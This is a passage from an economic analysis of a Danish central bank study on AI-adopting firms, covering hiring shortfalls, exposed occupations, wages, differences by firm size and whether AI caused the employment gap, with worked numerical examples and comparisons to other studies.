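| Controls | separate constants for industry, size and month | industry-by-month cells |

The change in controls is probably the most important. In the June equation, each industry has one constant for the whole period, and μ(t) is the same for all industries. An industry-specific slump in 2024, such as the one among the imagined IT consultancies, would therefore remain partly in the gap. Industry-by-month cells remove it. Bonin and colleagues also find that industries with high AI exposure contain more shrinking firms of all kinds, so the June design probably attributed some of that weakness to adopters. The fall from 8% to 6% is what one would expect after correcting this.

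Comparing firms within the narrower six-digit industries is fairer, but it means the September estimate depends on fewer firms than the sample contains. The Danish classification has several hundred of these industries, and the linked sample in June had 4,468 firms, so many industries must contain only a few surveyed firms. An industry in which none or all of the surveyed firms had adopted AI cannot contribute to the gap.

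The other changes could have moved the result in either direction. The two versions may not include exactly the same adopters. If the June trends went back to 2018, they also included the pandemic. For a firm that had closed for part of 2020, the slope could then be very different from one fitted to 2021 and 2022 alone.

Over two years, the estimates range from 6% to 14% depending on the design, but adopters fall behind in all of them. The September figures are the better ones to use because they come from a stricter comparison within industries. In those figures, the gap grew from zero in January 2023 to 6% two years later and 11% by late 2025. At the earlier pace it would have reached only about 8% or 9%, so adopters fell behind faster in 2025 than in the two years before.

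## How far did employment fall behind, and in which jobs?

Bonin and colleagues found that employment at firms that adopted AI was 6% below its earlier trend after two years and 11% below by late 2025. For a firm on track to have 50 full-time equivalent employees (FTEs), that means three fewer jobs after two years and five or six fewer by late 2025. Adopters with fewer than 100 FTEs ended up about 15% below trend, while larger adopters stayed on trend.

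The gap has widened steadily since 2023. If AI had removed a fixed amount of work once, the gap would have levelled off as soon as the firms had adjusted, which need not take long. A firm of 50 that loses a quarter of its staff every year can shed six jobs in about six months by hiring nobody. Few firms would need almost three years. So either the adopters kept finding more work for AI to do, or something else held back their growth throughout. The first explanation is plausible, because AI tools improved a great deal over the period and text tools spread quickly among firms, but the average gap alone is consistent with both.

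### Fewer hires, with no rise in departures to explain the gap

The decline came from reduced hiring rather than separations. The clearest evidence is the number of workers with less than two years at an adopting firm, which was about 24% (28 log points) below trend by late 2025.

The number of recently hired staff is probably a better measure than a count of hires. In the June version, Bonin and colleagues also used the logarithm of quarterly hires, which is undefined for a quarter with no hires. A firm with ten employees that hires two or three people a year has at least one such quarter every year, and excluding those quarters would leave out firms that had stopped hiring altogether. The number of recently hired staff is rarely zero. But it could also fall because new employees left sooner than before, so a fall suggests less hiring only when read together with the result for separations.

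A firm can fall this far behind without dismissing anyone. The adopter in the earlier example had 50 FTEs in January 2023, had been growing by 4 log points a year and still had 50 in October 2025. If a quarter of its staff leave each year, whatever their age or tenure, it would at first have to hire about 14.5 people a year to stay on its trend, 12.5 to replace those who leave and 2 to grow. By October 2025 it would have to hire about 16 a year, because a larger firm has more leavers to replace. Instead it hires only the 12.5 replacements each year and stays at 50.

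| January 2023 to October 2025 | If the firm had stayed on its trend | With 12.5 hires a year |
|---|---|---|
| People hired | 42 | 34 |
| People who left | 36 | 34 |
| FTEs in October 2025 | 56 | 50 |
| of whom with the firm for less than two years | 25 | 20 |
| of whom with the firm for longer | 31 | 30 |

The firm has six fewer employees than its trend implies, five of them in the group with less than two years' tenure. That group is 20% (22 log points) below its trend, while longer-serving staff are about 3% below theirs. The firm has hired eight fewer people, but two of those eight would have left before October 2025.

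The size of the fall in recent hires depends on the assumption that a quarter of staff leave each year. With turnover of about 17% a year, the same firm would need 10.5 hires a year at first but make 8.5, and its recently hired staff would end up 28 log points below trend, as in the study. The study's figures are averages over many firms, so 17% is not necessarily the adopters' actual turnover. But shortfalls of 11% in all staff and 28 log points in recent hires are what one would expect if firms simply hired less.

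Bonin and colleagues contrast reduced hiring with "layoffs" in their abstract, but their result covers all separations, including resignations. Some adopters may have dismissed more people while fewer of their staff resigned, perhaps because they saw fewer openings elsewhere, leaving total separations unchanged. French data give some reason to consider this. According to Banque de France's *Generative AI*, permanent hires of young people have fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but contract terminations have also declined.

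The average age of adopters' workforces also rose measurably. This follows from the fall in hiring, even if firms did not prefer older applicants, because new employees are usually younger than existing staff. If the recent hires in the example are 34 years old on average and everyone else is 45, the average age in October 2025 is about half a year higher than it would have been had the firm stayed on its trend.

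### Exposed occupations and the rest

At adopting firms, employment in AI-exposed occupations, the ones AI is expected to affect most, fell to about 25% below trend, compared with 7% in other occupations.

The two figures also suggest that roughly half of the missing jobs were in occupations not classed as exposed. If the 25% and 7% shortfalls cover the same firms and the same time as the overall 11%, exposed occupations must make up about 22% of the adopters' expected employment, because 0.22 × 25% + 0.78 × 7% is about 11%. A firm on course for 50 FTEs would then have 11 in exposed occupations and 39 in others. A 25% shortfall in the first group and a 7% shortfall in the second each come to just under three FTEs.

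If AI only took over tasks in exposed occupations, employment in the others should have stayed on trend, or risen if lower costs had brought in more customers. The 7% shortfall in those other occupations has several possible explanations. A firm with fewer analysts needs fewer people to manage and support them, and any cut-off on a continuous exposure index leaves some moderately exposed jobs in the less exposed group. Adopters may also have been growing more slowly for reasons unrelated to AI, which would reduce hiring in every kind of job. But a general slowdown would not easily explain the 18-percentage-point difference between the two groups, so that difference is better evidence of a link with AI than the 25% shortfall in exposed occupations alone.

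The June slides are unclear about what kind of exposure is involved. Bonin and colleagues used the heading "AI-substitutable jobs" for this result, but in the text below it they described the occupations as highly exposed to augmentation. Substitution normally means that AI can do the work instead of a person, whereas augmentation means that it helps the person do more.

Employment can fall in either case. In the accounting office described at the beginning, AI made every accountant more productive, so the office needed fewer of them until new business came in. A fall in augmented jobs would therefore mean that adopters' sales had not grown enough to keep everyone busy, and would not show that AI was doing whole jobs by itself.

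### Young and university-educated workers

Employment fell more sharply among young, university-educated workers than among others. In June, Bonin and colleagues set the age cutoff at 30 and reported the same pattern with all three sets of weights, so the result does not depend on giving the smallest firms most of the weight.

B.T.'s *Analyse* (2026) reports that the central bank's companion analysis, published in September, also found the slower employment growth especially clear among younger employees and those with longer educations. It is less certain that young graduates in particular were worst affected, because the June charts divide the workforce by age and by education separately. A fall among under-30s without degrees and another among graduates in their forties would produce the same two charts. The September paper's phrase "young, university-educated workers" suggests workers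 who are both, but it could also refer to two separate comparisons.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) found a similar pattern by age in American payroll data, with a 16% relative decline in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations.

The Danish result by age is weak evidence that AI does the work firms used to give to beginners, because any cut in hiring affects young people most, even one caused by the loss of a large customer. Suppose that under-30s make up 40% of the recent hires in the 50-person firm and 10% of the longer-serving staff. On its trend, the firm would have had about 13 employees under 30 in October 2025, but it had 11. That is a shortfall of 16%, compared with 9% among older employees, even though the firm reduced its hiring of young and older applicants by the same proportion.

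A better test would use the ages of adopters' new hires. If AI replaces beginners' work, under-30s should make up a smaller share of new hires than before, but if firms are just hiring fewer people overall, that share should stay the same.

The decline is steepest among university graduates, which is harder to explain in this way. Graduates are not obviously more common among recent hires than among other staff, and cafés and shops, where turnover is high, employ few of them. The result also fits what AI can do. But it adds less to the occupational result than it may seem to, because exposed occupations employ many graduates, so the two results probably reflect many of the same missing jobs.

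University graduates are also a minority in the study's firms, so a steep decline in their employment at some of these firms may not show up in national figures. In June, Bonin and colleagues saw no clear gap opening between the national employment rates of young people and others.

### Wages

Average hourly wages at adopters did not diverge from those at comparison firms in either version of the study. In September, Bonin and colleagues concluded that "the entire adjustment runs through employment". Xinhua and B.T. made the broader claim that there were no signs that wages had been affected.

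The comparison does not fully support the broader statement. In June, Bonin and colleagues warned that the absence of a wage effect was "partly a property of the design". Firms in one industry hire from the same labour market, so a fall in the going wage, as in the earlier example of the translators, also lowers pay at firms without AI and leaves no gap between them and firms that use it.

A rise in pay would be hidden in the same way. If accountants who can work with AI became more valuable, offices would compete for them until pay had risen everywhere, including at offices that did not use AI.

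The comparison can detect whether adopters started to pay differently from their rivals. They might, for example, have shared the gains from AI with their staff through higher pay, or cut the pay of employees who had become easier to replace but were reluctant to move. Neither seems to have happened enough to change average pay. This is consistent with the survey, in which about half of the adopters reported that AI had not yet been profitable, so those firms had little extra to share.

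Even this conclusion is about average pay, which also changes when the mix of employees changes. If recent hires in the 50-person firm earn 210 kroner an hour and longer-serving staff earn 260, the drop in hiring raises the average from about 238 to 240 kroner, or 1%, without anyone getting a raise. Losing graduates lowers the average, because they tend to earn more. The two effects may roughly cancel out at the adopters, but individual employees' pay could still have changed slightly while the average stayed flat. The wage register makes it possible to avoid this problem by following the same people from month to month.

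Detecting a change in the going wage would require comparing occupations across the whole labour market instead of firms within an industry. The June slides come close to this with a chart of hourly wages by age for all of Denmark, in which Bonin and colleagues see no clear divergence since January 2023. That is some evidence against a general fall in young people's pay. But each age group includes every occupation, so the chart would hardly show a fall in pay confined to the most exposed jobs.

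## Why does the gap appear only in smaller firms?

By late 2025, adopters with fewer than 100 FTEs had fallen about 16 log points, or 15%, below trend, while larger adopters were "statistically flat", in Bonin and colleagues' words. This fits the average gap of 11% if smaller firms carry just under three quarters of the weight (0.73 × 16 = 11.7 log points, or 11%), which is plausible for an estimate that counts firms rather than jobs.

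The size split is new in the September version. In June, Bonin and colleagues divided the decline by age, education and occupation but not by firm size, and they found the same qualitative pattern when they weighted firms by FTEs. That result fits somewhat poorly with a gap only in smaller firms. If large firms employ, say, 80% of the adopters' staff and have no gap, weighting by employment should have reduced June's 8% to about 2%. The June result may partly reflect a slump in industries where large firms had adopted AI, which the weaker controls in that version did not remove.

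### What "statistically flat" rules out

A result is statistically flat when its confidence interval includes zero. In a hypothetical case where the estimate for large adopters is −2% with a standard error of 3 percentage points, the 95% interval would run from about −8% to +4%. That interval would exclude a 15% shortfall at large firms, but not a 5% one.

A significant effect in small firms and an insignificant one in large firms do not prove that the two groups differ. Suppose small adopters are 16 points below trend and large adopters 6 points below, each with a standard error of 5. Only the first result is significant, but the difference between them is 10 points with a standard error of about 7, so the gap could be due to chance. The split by firm size is convincing only if the confidence interval for the difference excludes zero.

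The survey covers all large firms, which helps precision, but few large firms do not use AI. According to Aarhus Universitet, 75% of the largest Danish firms used AI in 2025. A large adopter may therefore have few or no comparison firms of its own size in its detailed industry.

A small percentage gap can also mean many jobs at a large firm. A 2% shortfall at a firm expected to have 500 full-time-equivalent jobs is ten jobs, compared with seven or eight for a 15% shortfall at a firm expected to have 50.

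Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, show how a steady headcount can hide a large change in hiring. They studied 5,414 multinational firms that already used GitHub to store and review code and could buy its AI coding assistant, Copilot, from January 2023. The firms had regular contract reviews with GitHub, on dates set before Copilot existed, and buying Copilot was easier during a review. Raymond and Dillon could therefore compare firms with early and late reviews, which adopted AI at different times but had no obvious reason to grow at different rates.

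Among firms that adopted Copilot because of an early review, quarterly hiring of technical staff was 29% lower after a year. Separations and the number of technical staff did not change measurably. The average firm had about 8,000 employees, and its technical hires fell from 55 to 39 a quarter, a difference of 0.2% of its workforce. If hiring stayed that low for 11 quarters with no change in departures, the firm would have 176 fewer employees, or 2.2%. A shortfall of that size could easily look like no change in the Danish data, although most Danish firms with 100 or more FTEs are far smaller than these multinationals.

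### Which of the smaller adopters fell behind

An average shortfall of 16 log points could come from a few adopters that shrank drastically. If one adopter in 20 had shrunk to 4% of its expected size and the other 19 were exactly on trend, the average would be 16 log points below trend.

To check this, Bonin and colleagues compared the whole distribution of growth relative to trend between adopters and comparison firms with fewer than 100 FTEs. They ranked the firms in each group from weakest to strongest growth and compared firms at the same rank. The table illustrates this with five invented firms in each group, showing departures from trend in log points.

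| Rank within the group | Comparison firm | Adopter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest growth | −50 | −70 | −20 |
| Second weakest | −20 | −50 | −30 |
| Middle | −5 | −30 | −25 |
| Second strongest | +10 | +5 | −5 |
| Strongest growth | +30 | +30 | 0 |
| Average | −7 | −23 | −16 |

In the study, the fastest-growing AI adopters grew about as much as the fastest-growing comparison firms, while adopters at the median and below grew significantly less than comparison firms at the same rank. Adopters at the very bottom also seemed to grow less, but the confidence bands there are too wide to be sure.

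A natural reading of the gap is that firms with plenty of new orders hired people whether or not they used AI, while adopters with little new business left posts empty. A few collapsing firms can't explain the gap, because it appears at the median. It is also unlikely that AI saved every adopter the same share of its labour, because the fastest-growing adopters would then have fallen behind too.

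Firms' reasons for adopting AI may also matter. *What separates firms that use AI intensively from firms that don't?* (Chaloupka, Lalinský and Lopez-Garcia, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 5,000 euro area firms. Firms at an early stage of adoption often used AI to cut costs and work more efficiently, while intensive users more often mentioned growth, including growth in employment. If Danish adopters differ in the same way, the firms using AI to expand could be near the top of the distribution and those using it to save money further down.

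But equal growth at the top does not show that AI made no difference to the fastest growers, because a comparison by rank does not track the same firm with and without AI. AI could have lifted some adopters from the middle to the top and pushed others down, leaving the top of the distribution unchanged.

### Large adopters changed their mix of jobs

Large adopters also moved employment out of AI-exposed occupations and into others, while their total headcount stayed on trend. For example, a firm's trend might put it at 300 FTEs, with 66 in exposed occupations and 234 in others. If it ends up with 56 and 244, exposed employment is 15% below trend and other employment is 4% above, but the total is still 300.

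A firm can change its mix of jobs without retraining anyone, for example by not replacing a retiring bookkeeper and hiring an extra warehouse worker. The wage register could show whether existing employees changed jobs or firms hired different people.

Small and large adopters both reduced exposed employment relative to trend, but only large adopters made up for it elsewhere.

Bonin and colleagues found a sharp decline in exposed occupations at small adopters. Their averages suggest that less exposed jobs there were affected too. Across all adopters, employment in those jobs was 7% below trend. If large adopters were above trend and made up about a quarter of the average, small adopters must have been at least 9% below it. This strengthens the case that weaker growth in general played a part.

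### Possible explanations

The study's abstract reports the size difference but doesn't explain it. The explanations in the table are inferences from how large and small firms work, and more than one may be true.

| Possible explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Large firms can move people to other work | Fewer exposed jobs, more jobs elsewhere in the firm and the same headcount |
| AI reaches a smaller part of a large firm | A small percentage fall in exposed jobs and little change in other jobs |
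| The owner of a small firm can decide to skip a hire | Less hiring, especially at firms with little new business |
| Large firms gain more sales from AI | Faster sales growth at large adopters than at similar firms without AI |
| Small firms' trends are less precise | A wider spread in both directions, at adopters and comparison firms alike |

Larger firms may find it easier to move people to other work, which would fit well with the change in job mix at large adopters. A company with 300 employees usually has vacancies in several departments, whereas an architect's office with 12 may have nowhere to put a surplus draughtsman. However, the American evidence gives no sign of more internal moves. Raymond and Dillon found that external hiring of experienced software engineers fell by about 13% at firms that adopted Copilot, but the number of such posts filled from within did not change. Large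 Danish firms may likewise have changed their job mix mainly through whom they hired.

Arithmetic does not support the idea that AI can save a small firm a whole employee but a large firm only fractions of many. If AI saves 5% of everyone's time, a ten-person office saves half a job. It may skip one hire or none, but 20 such offices would on average save ten jobs out of 200, the same as one firm with 200 employees. If anything, the large firm can more easily combine the time saved by different employees into whole jobs.

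A better explanation is who decides whether to replace someone who leaves. The owner of a ten-person office who sees that the work is getting done can choose not to hire and keep the money that would have gone on a salary. A department head in a large company may gain nothing by giving up a post, and so has reason to find the team other work. This would fit both the fall in hiring and the weak growth at the median and below, but neither result shows how firms made these decisions.

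Judging by the content of the jobs, AI should replace new hires more easily in large firms than in small ones. In *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, Rost and Stephany (2026) asked managers at 1,435 German firms to imagine a lasting need for extra capacity, and described the work to some as standardised and to others as requiring judgement and knowledge of the context. Managers who read about the complex work were less willing to use AI instead of hiring a beginner, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale. Jobs in small firms are often closer to the complex kind, since an assistant there may answer the phone, send invoices and deal with unusual problems, while a large firm can hire someone only to process invoices.

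Large firms may have kept their headcount on trend because AI brought in more business. European evidence of larger productivity gains in medium-sized and large firms is consistent with this. But higher sales should also have sustained employment in jobs exposed to AI, unless AI did most of the extra work in those jobs. Company accounts could help test this explanation by showing whether sales rose faster at large adopters than at comparable firms.

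Trends are less precise for small firms because chance vacancies distort them most. These random errors should widen the distribution without lowering its average, so they can explain the wide confidence bands at the bottom but not, on their own, a lower median among adopters.

### How much of the firm uses AI

Large firms are more likely to use AI than small ones, so lower adoption does not explain why they show no gap. In May 2026, 37% of American firms with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 32% of those with 100–249 and less than 20% of those with four or fewer, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). It is less clear how much of each firm uses AI.

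The US Census Bureau asked firms about their use of AI in a supplement to its regular business survey between November 2025 and early 2026. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of firms, employing 32% of workers, used AI in at least one business function, such as marketing or human resources. Of those firms, 57% used it in three or fewer of the 15 functions covered. Sales and marketing was the most common, followed by strategy and IT.

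Three functions can make up most of a small firm but only a modest part of a large one. If AI reduces staffing by 15% wherever people use it, a 20-person firm where everyone uses it would have three fewer jobs. A 500-person firm where only a fifth of staff use it would have 15 fewer, or 3% of its staff, and its employment could look flat.

A large firm that reports not using AI is also more likely to have employees who do. If each employee has a 2% chance of using AI, a firm of 20 has a one-in-three chance of having at least one user, while a firm of 200 is almost certain to have one. Large adopters and large comparison firms may therefore differ less in their actual use of AI than small ones do, which would shrink the measured gap among large firms.

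Chaloupka and colleagues found that, among European firms using AI, intensive use was relatively more common in small firms, but the difference appears small in data from the European Central Bank (ECB). About 7% of all euro area firms describe their use as significant, with similar shares across size classes. If 65% of small firms and 85% of large firms use AI, that 7% corresponds to 11% of the small firms that use AI and 8% of the large ones. Most users in both groups use AI lightly, so intensity alone can hardly explain a 15% shortfall in small firms and none in large ones.

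In the Census results, firms that used AI in more functions, or had invested more in changing their operations around it, were more likely to report that AI had reduced their employment. Once Bonney and colleagues took these two factors into account, employees' use of AI for individual tasks had no significant link with job cuts. Only 2% of firms reported a reduction in employment. According to Bonney and colleagues' summary of the study, 71% of the firms that had replaced tasks with AI had replaced only a small number.

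The 2% probably misses some of what the Danish register records, because a manager who leaves a vacancy unfilled may not count it as a job cut caused by AI. Only about 10% of the businesses contacted took part, though that still gave 117,000 responses. But if the pattern holds in Denmark, the largest declines should be at firms that have reorganised their work around AI, and few small Danish firms seem to have done so.

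### Do small Danish firms use AI enough?

In late 2024, Statistics Denmark surveyed firms with 5 to 500 FTEs for two Danish universities, and 2,166 completed the questionnaire, a response rate of 22%. *Kunstig intelligens i små og mellemstore virksomheder* (Christensen, Hellsten and colleagues, 2025) reports that AI use was common at every size, from 60% of firms with 15–19 employees to 85% of those with 100–500.

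Most of this use was light. Of the firms using AI, 70% used it to produce text, for example to answer emails or translate, and 47% used it for administration or managing business processes. Only 15% said they used AI to a high or very high degree for analysing or producing text, and 9% said the same of automating or supporting workflows. 7% said AI was strongly integrated into both their internal processes and their products or services. Firms mostly used it for routine tasks, and 53% disagreed that they used it for complex or unpredictable ones.

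This can't easily explain a 15% shortfall in staff. Suppose that the 15% of firms using AI heavily for text saved 30% of their labour, which is a very generous figure, that the rest saved 5%, and that no extra sales created new work. The average saving would still be only about 9%. Only 35% of firms mentioned lower costs as a reason for adopting AI. The most common reason was higher productivity (61%), although a firm can also raise productivity by producing the same amount with fewer people.

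Danmarks Erhvervsfremmebestyrelse's survey *SMV'er og kunstig intelligens* found that in autumn 2025, three out of four AI users among small and medium-sized firms had still only experimented with common tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot. The 2023 adopters in the central bank's study may have been further along, since almost half of the AI users in the survey had used AI for less than a year. The study also measured the 15% shortfall a year later, when the tools were better. The survey includes many firms with fewer than ten employees, which are too small for the study and saw less potential in AI than larger firms.

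The evidence explains the lack of a gap at large firms better than the gap at small ones. Large adopters changed their mix of jobs, and AI may have reached only part of each firm. At small adopters, the gap seems too large for the amount of AI these firms probably used, and some of the missing jobs were in occupations with little exposure to AI.

Some owners may have hired less because of what they expected AI to do later. Before the experiment, Rost and Stephany asked the German managers how AI would affect their hiring over the next two years. On average, the managers expected to hire fewer beginners and, to a lesser extent, fewer experienced staff. A small firm that is unsure whether it will still need a junior employee in two years can wait before filling the post, even if AI has saved it little work so far. If this happened in Denmark, hiring should recover at firms where AI turns out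 to be less useful than the owner expected.

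## Did AI cause the gap?

Bonin and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. They write in a footnote that "AI usage and employment are likely jointly determined by an overarching strategy", and they present their results as differences between firms that chose AI and similar firms that did not.

Some newspapers went further. B.T. ran the headline "AI makes Danish firms hire fewer" (translated), and Politiken's most-read list included *Nu ser Nationalbanken konsekvenserne af kunstig intelligens* (2026) under a headline attributing the fall in hiring to AI. Xinhua wrote more carefully that firms hire fewer workers "after adopting AI". The central bank titled its own analysis "The transition has begun". But Myllerup (2026), in *Nationalbanken*, reported for the business daily Børsen that Krogstrup called the slowdown only a sign that firms are adapting and would not call it a sign that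 AI is taking Danish jobs.

If AI caused the gap, the 2023 adopters would have employed more people in late 2025 without AI. Nobody can observe how many people they would have employed, so the study estimates this by extending each firm's earlier employment trend and adjusting for what happened at the comparison firms. The estimate could be too high for several reasons. AI probably explains part of the gap, and the main evidence is that the shortfall is much larger in occupations exposed to AI. The published estimates do not show how large that part is.

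### A plan to hold down headcount

Suppose the owner of a growing 50-person firm decides in late 2022 to stop expanding, and buys AI tools to help the existing staff cope. By October 2025 the firm's employment is well below its trend. Whether AI caused the shortfall depends on what the owner would have done without the tools, which the wage register doesn't show. AI caused none of it if the owner would have stopped hiring anyway and let the staff work harder, but most of it if the owner would have given up the plan after six months because the staff couldn't keep up.

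This explanation fits the evidence that small Danish firms use AI too lightly to save 15% of their labour, since the plan could account for the rest of the gap. But only about a third of the small and medium-sized firms that Christensen and colleagues surveyed gave lower costs as a reason for adopting AI. Some firms adopt AI because they plan to grow, which would make the gap smaller than AI's true effect.

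The study's design does little to account for differences in plans between firms in the same industry. Reweighting the comparison firms by their past size and wages does not make their plans alike. A longer history would not help much either, because a plan made in late 2022 would not show up in employment in 2021. Roth points out in *Pre-test with Caution*, a 2022 paper on event studies, that extra years of earlier data add little if events just before the treatment decide who gets it.

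Economists can separate AI's effect on employment from firms' staffing plans if something unrelated to those plans pushes some firms to adopt AI. Raymond and Dillon used the dates of contract reviews and found a large fall in technical hiring. Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues used the adoption rates of similar American firms to predict which European firms would adopt AI, and found no loss of employment. The 2023 adopters in Denmark chose AI for their own reasons, which may have included their staffing plans.

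### A return to normal growth

In 2021 and 2022, firms were recovering from the pandemic. Those that grew unusually fast had money for new technology, and perhaps more work than their staff could handle, so they may have been more likely to adopt AI. If they then returned to normal growth, they would have fallen below a trend fitted to the years of fast growth, with or without AI.

The table shows an invented case in which AI has no effect at all. All figures are in log points.

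| | Adopters | Comparison firms |
|---|---|---|
| Growth per year in 2021–2022 | 8 | 3 |
| Normal growth per year, from 2023 | 3 | 2 |
| Trend too steep by, per year | 5 | 1 |
| Rise by October 2025 according to the trend | 22 | 8.25 |
| Actual rise by October 2025 | 8.25 | 5.5 |
| Departure from trend | −13.75 | −2.75 |

The gap is −13.75 − (−2.75) = −11 log points. The adopters' trend is too steep by 4 points a year relative to the comparison firms' trend, which adds up to 11 points over 2.75 years. The gap opens in January 2023 and widens in a straight line, much like the gap in the study.

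An error of this size is plausible. For a firm with 50 FTEs, 4 log points a year means growing by two more people a year than normal during the recovery, and for a firm with 20, by less than one.

A steady trend error doesn't fully match the timing of the gap, though. An error of 4 points a year would produce a gap of 8 points after two years, but the study found 6%. An error small enough to match the 6% would produce only about 8% by late 2025, but the study found 11%. So a trend error alone doesn't explain why the adopters fell behind faster in 2025, unless the difference is due to chance.

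A return to normal growth could also explain why only smaller firms have a gap. A ten-person firm grows by 10% when it hires one person, which is a poor guide to its future growth, while a firm of 500 must add 50 people and probably has a more lasting reason to do so. Random errors in small firms' trends cancel out on average, but not if a good year makes a firm more likely to adopt AI.

Suppose that adopters of every size grew 7 log points a year faster than the comparison firms in 2021–2022, and that 80% of this lead was temporary at small firms and 20% at large ones. The relative trend would be too steep by 5.6 points a year for small adopters and 1.4 for large ones. That error alone would produce a gap of about 15 points among small firms and 4 among large ones by October 2025. Bonin and colleagues found a gap of 16 points among small firms and no significant gap among large ones.

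The study's comparison of the whole growth distribution among small firms does not settle whether AI caused the gap. If every adopter's trend were too steep by the same amount, the fastest-growing adopters would also have fallen behind, and they did not. But if only some adopters had an unusually good recovery, those firms would fall into the lower part of the distribution and leave the top unchanged, which is roughly what the study found.

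Pulito and colleagues provide better evidence against this explanation. They found that Danish firms' capacities, such as their size, digital infrastructure and educated staff, mattered more for AI adoption than their performance did. If recent success had little to do with adoption, there is no obvious reason why adopters' trends should be too steep. However, a survey that less than a quarter of firms answered could miss a lead of a few log points a year.

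The June version allows another rough check, because its data began in 2018. Suppose that adopters gained an extra 4 log points a year in 2021 and 2022 only. Their employment would then be 2 points higher than normal on average in 2021 and 6 points higher in 2022. A line through the five yearly averages from 2018 to 2022 would be too steep by (1 × 2 + 2 × 6) / 10 = 1.4 points a year. After two years, this would produce a gap of less than 3 points, compared with the 8% that Bonin and colleagues reported in June.

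If the researchers fitted the June trends to all five years, as the slides suggest, a temporary boom can hardly explain most of that estimate. But the check is not decisive, because some of the 8% probably came from slumps in particular industries, and the June controls did not fully remove their effect.

### Why the flat line before 2023 is weak reassurance

The flat coefficients before 2023 do not rule out a return to normal growth, because Bonin and colleagues fitted each firm's trend to those same years. The coefficients for 2021 and 2022 would also be zero in the invented case above, where AI has no effect.

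A milder version of this problem affects other event studies. *Interpreting Event-Studies from Recent Difference-in-Differences Methods* (2024) discusses methods that use the treated group's pre-treatment data to predict those same data. When all treated units start at the same time, this shrinks any pre-treatment difference between the groups, multiplying it by the untreated share of the sample. If 1,000 of 4,000 firms adopt AI, a true difference of 4 points before adoption appears as 3.

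Tests of earlier trends are often weak even without this problem. Roth ran simulations based on 12 articles from leading economics journals, and gave the two groups slightly different trends that the usual test would detect only half the time. In the most extreme case, the resulting bias was larger than the effect the article had reported, and a 95% confidence interval contained the true effect only 24% of the time. *Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026) reports that, in simulations with 1,000 units, the test missed a steady divergence of 0.05 standard deviations per period in 37% of cases.

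Relying on samples that pass the test can increase the bias. The samples that pass tend to be those in which chance has hidden the difference in trends, and the same chance errors can distort the later estimates. Roth found that the bias among samples that passed could be more than twice the bias across all samples.

A chart of both groups' average employment since 2018, without firm-specific trends removed, would be more informative because it would show whether 2021 and 2022 were unusual years for the adopters. In general, a long history is useful because it gives differences between groups more time to emerge, according to a World Bank blog post.

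### Interest rates and weak demand

Interest rates rose steeply in 2022 and 2023, just as the 2023 adopters started using AI. If higher rates or a loss of orders had hit those adopters harder than other firms, they would have hired less for reasons unrelated to AI.

Comparing firms in the same industry and month deals with much of this objection, but two firms in one industry can still have different customers. An IT consultancy that works for start-ups suffers more from high interest rates than one that works for municipalities, and it may also adopt AI sooner.

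Reweighting the comparison firms made the June gap larger, but it only partly addresses this explanation. The reweighting did not include debt, orders or type of customer, which matter most here.

The timing also fits poorly with an explanation based on interest rates. Danish rates fell from mid-2024, yet the gap widened faster in 2025 than before. Firms respond to lower rates with a delay, but if high rates were the cause, the gap's growth should at least have slowed.

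A study could adjust for demand by comparing firms with similar sales and prospects. The European Central Bank did something similar when it compared firms with and without AI, accounting for turnover, profitability and economic outlook, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI not yet replacing jobs in Europe ECB study finds* (2026). But AI may itself change a firm's sales. If AI brings in customers and the firm hires people to serve them, comparing it with firms that have the same sales hides those jobs. Adjusting for sales and orders from before adoption would avoid this problem, but would not account for a slump that began afterwards.

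### An unusual comparison group

In June, Bonin and colleagues compared the 2023 adopters with "never-adopters". They considered firms still without AI by 2025 too unusual to be a credible comparison group for new adopters. The comparison for the 2023 adopters has a similar problem if it also uses only firms that were still without AI in 2025.

Leaving out later adopters selects the comparison firms partly by what happened to them after 2022. Measuring each firm against its own trend accounts for lasting differences between firms, but not for this selection. Suppose 100 firms had no AI in 2023 and 40 of them adopted it by 2025. These 40 end up 10 log points below trend because of poor sales, and the other 60 stay on trend. If the 2023 adopters are 11 log points below trend, the gap is 11 points when they are compared with the 60 firms, but only 7 when they are compared with all 100.

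There is a good reason to leave the later adopters out, however, because if AI rather than poor sales pushed them below trend, including them would hide part of the effect. An alternative is to use them as comparison firms only until they start using AI. Since they were willing to adopt it, they may be more similar to the 2023 adopters than firms that still have no AI are.

The comparison firms may also have hired people whom the adopters would otherwise have hired. Krogstrup, quoted by Xinhua, suggested that people whom adopters did not hire had found jobs elsewhere. If an adopter ends up five FTEs below trend and a rival of the same size ends up five above because it hired those people, the gap between them is ten FTEs, twice the adopter's own shortfall.

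Unreported AI use at comparison firms would instead make the gap understate AI's effect, and such use may be common. Humlum and Vestergaard found that 41% of workers used AI chatbots even in workplaces without an AI policy.

### What hiring and exposed occupations add

That the adjustment came through hiring does little to separate AI from the other explanations. Firms can shrink relative to trend by leaving posts empty whether they are following a headcount plan, receiving fewer orders or returning to normal growth. Økonomisk Ugebrev describes this pattern in the United States and Britain, where firms in most sectors have become much less willing to hire but not much more willing to dismiss people. The hiring result mainly rules out a wave of closures and mass layoffs among adopters.

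The larger shortfall in exposed occupations (25%, compared with 7% elsewhere) is much better evidence, but something other than AI could still explain it. If adopters had hired unusually many office staff during the recovery, the trends for those jobs would be too steep. To produce the two shortfalls by October 2025, the relative trend would have to be too steep by about 10 log points a year in exposed occupations and 2.6 in others. In a firm with 11 FTEs in exposed jobs and 39 in others, that is only about one extra person a year in each group.

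Exposed jobs may also have been weakening for other reasons. Bonin and colleagues' June slides cite a 2026 paper by Morgan Frank and others, *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*. An owner who plans to cut office costs would also reduce employment in these jobs.

The shift at large adopters from occupations exposed to AI to other occupations is harder to explain without AI. Weak demand or slower growth would not normally increase hiring in other jobs. A deliberate move away from office work could, but it would not by itself explain why firms with AI made that move more than others in their industry. The evidence that AI changed the mix of jobs is therefore stronger than the evidence that it reduced the number of jobs.

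### How wrong would the trends have to be?

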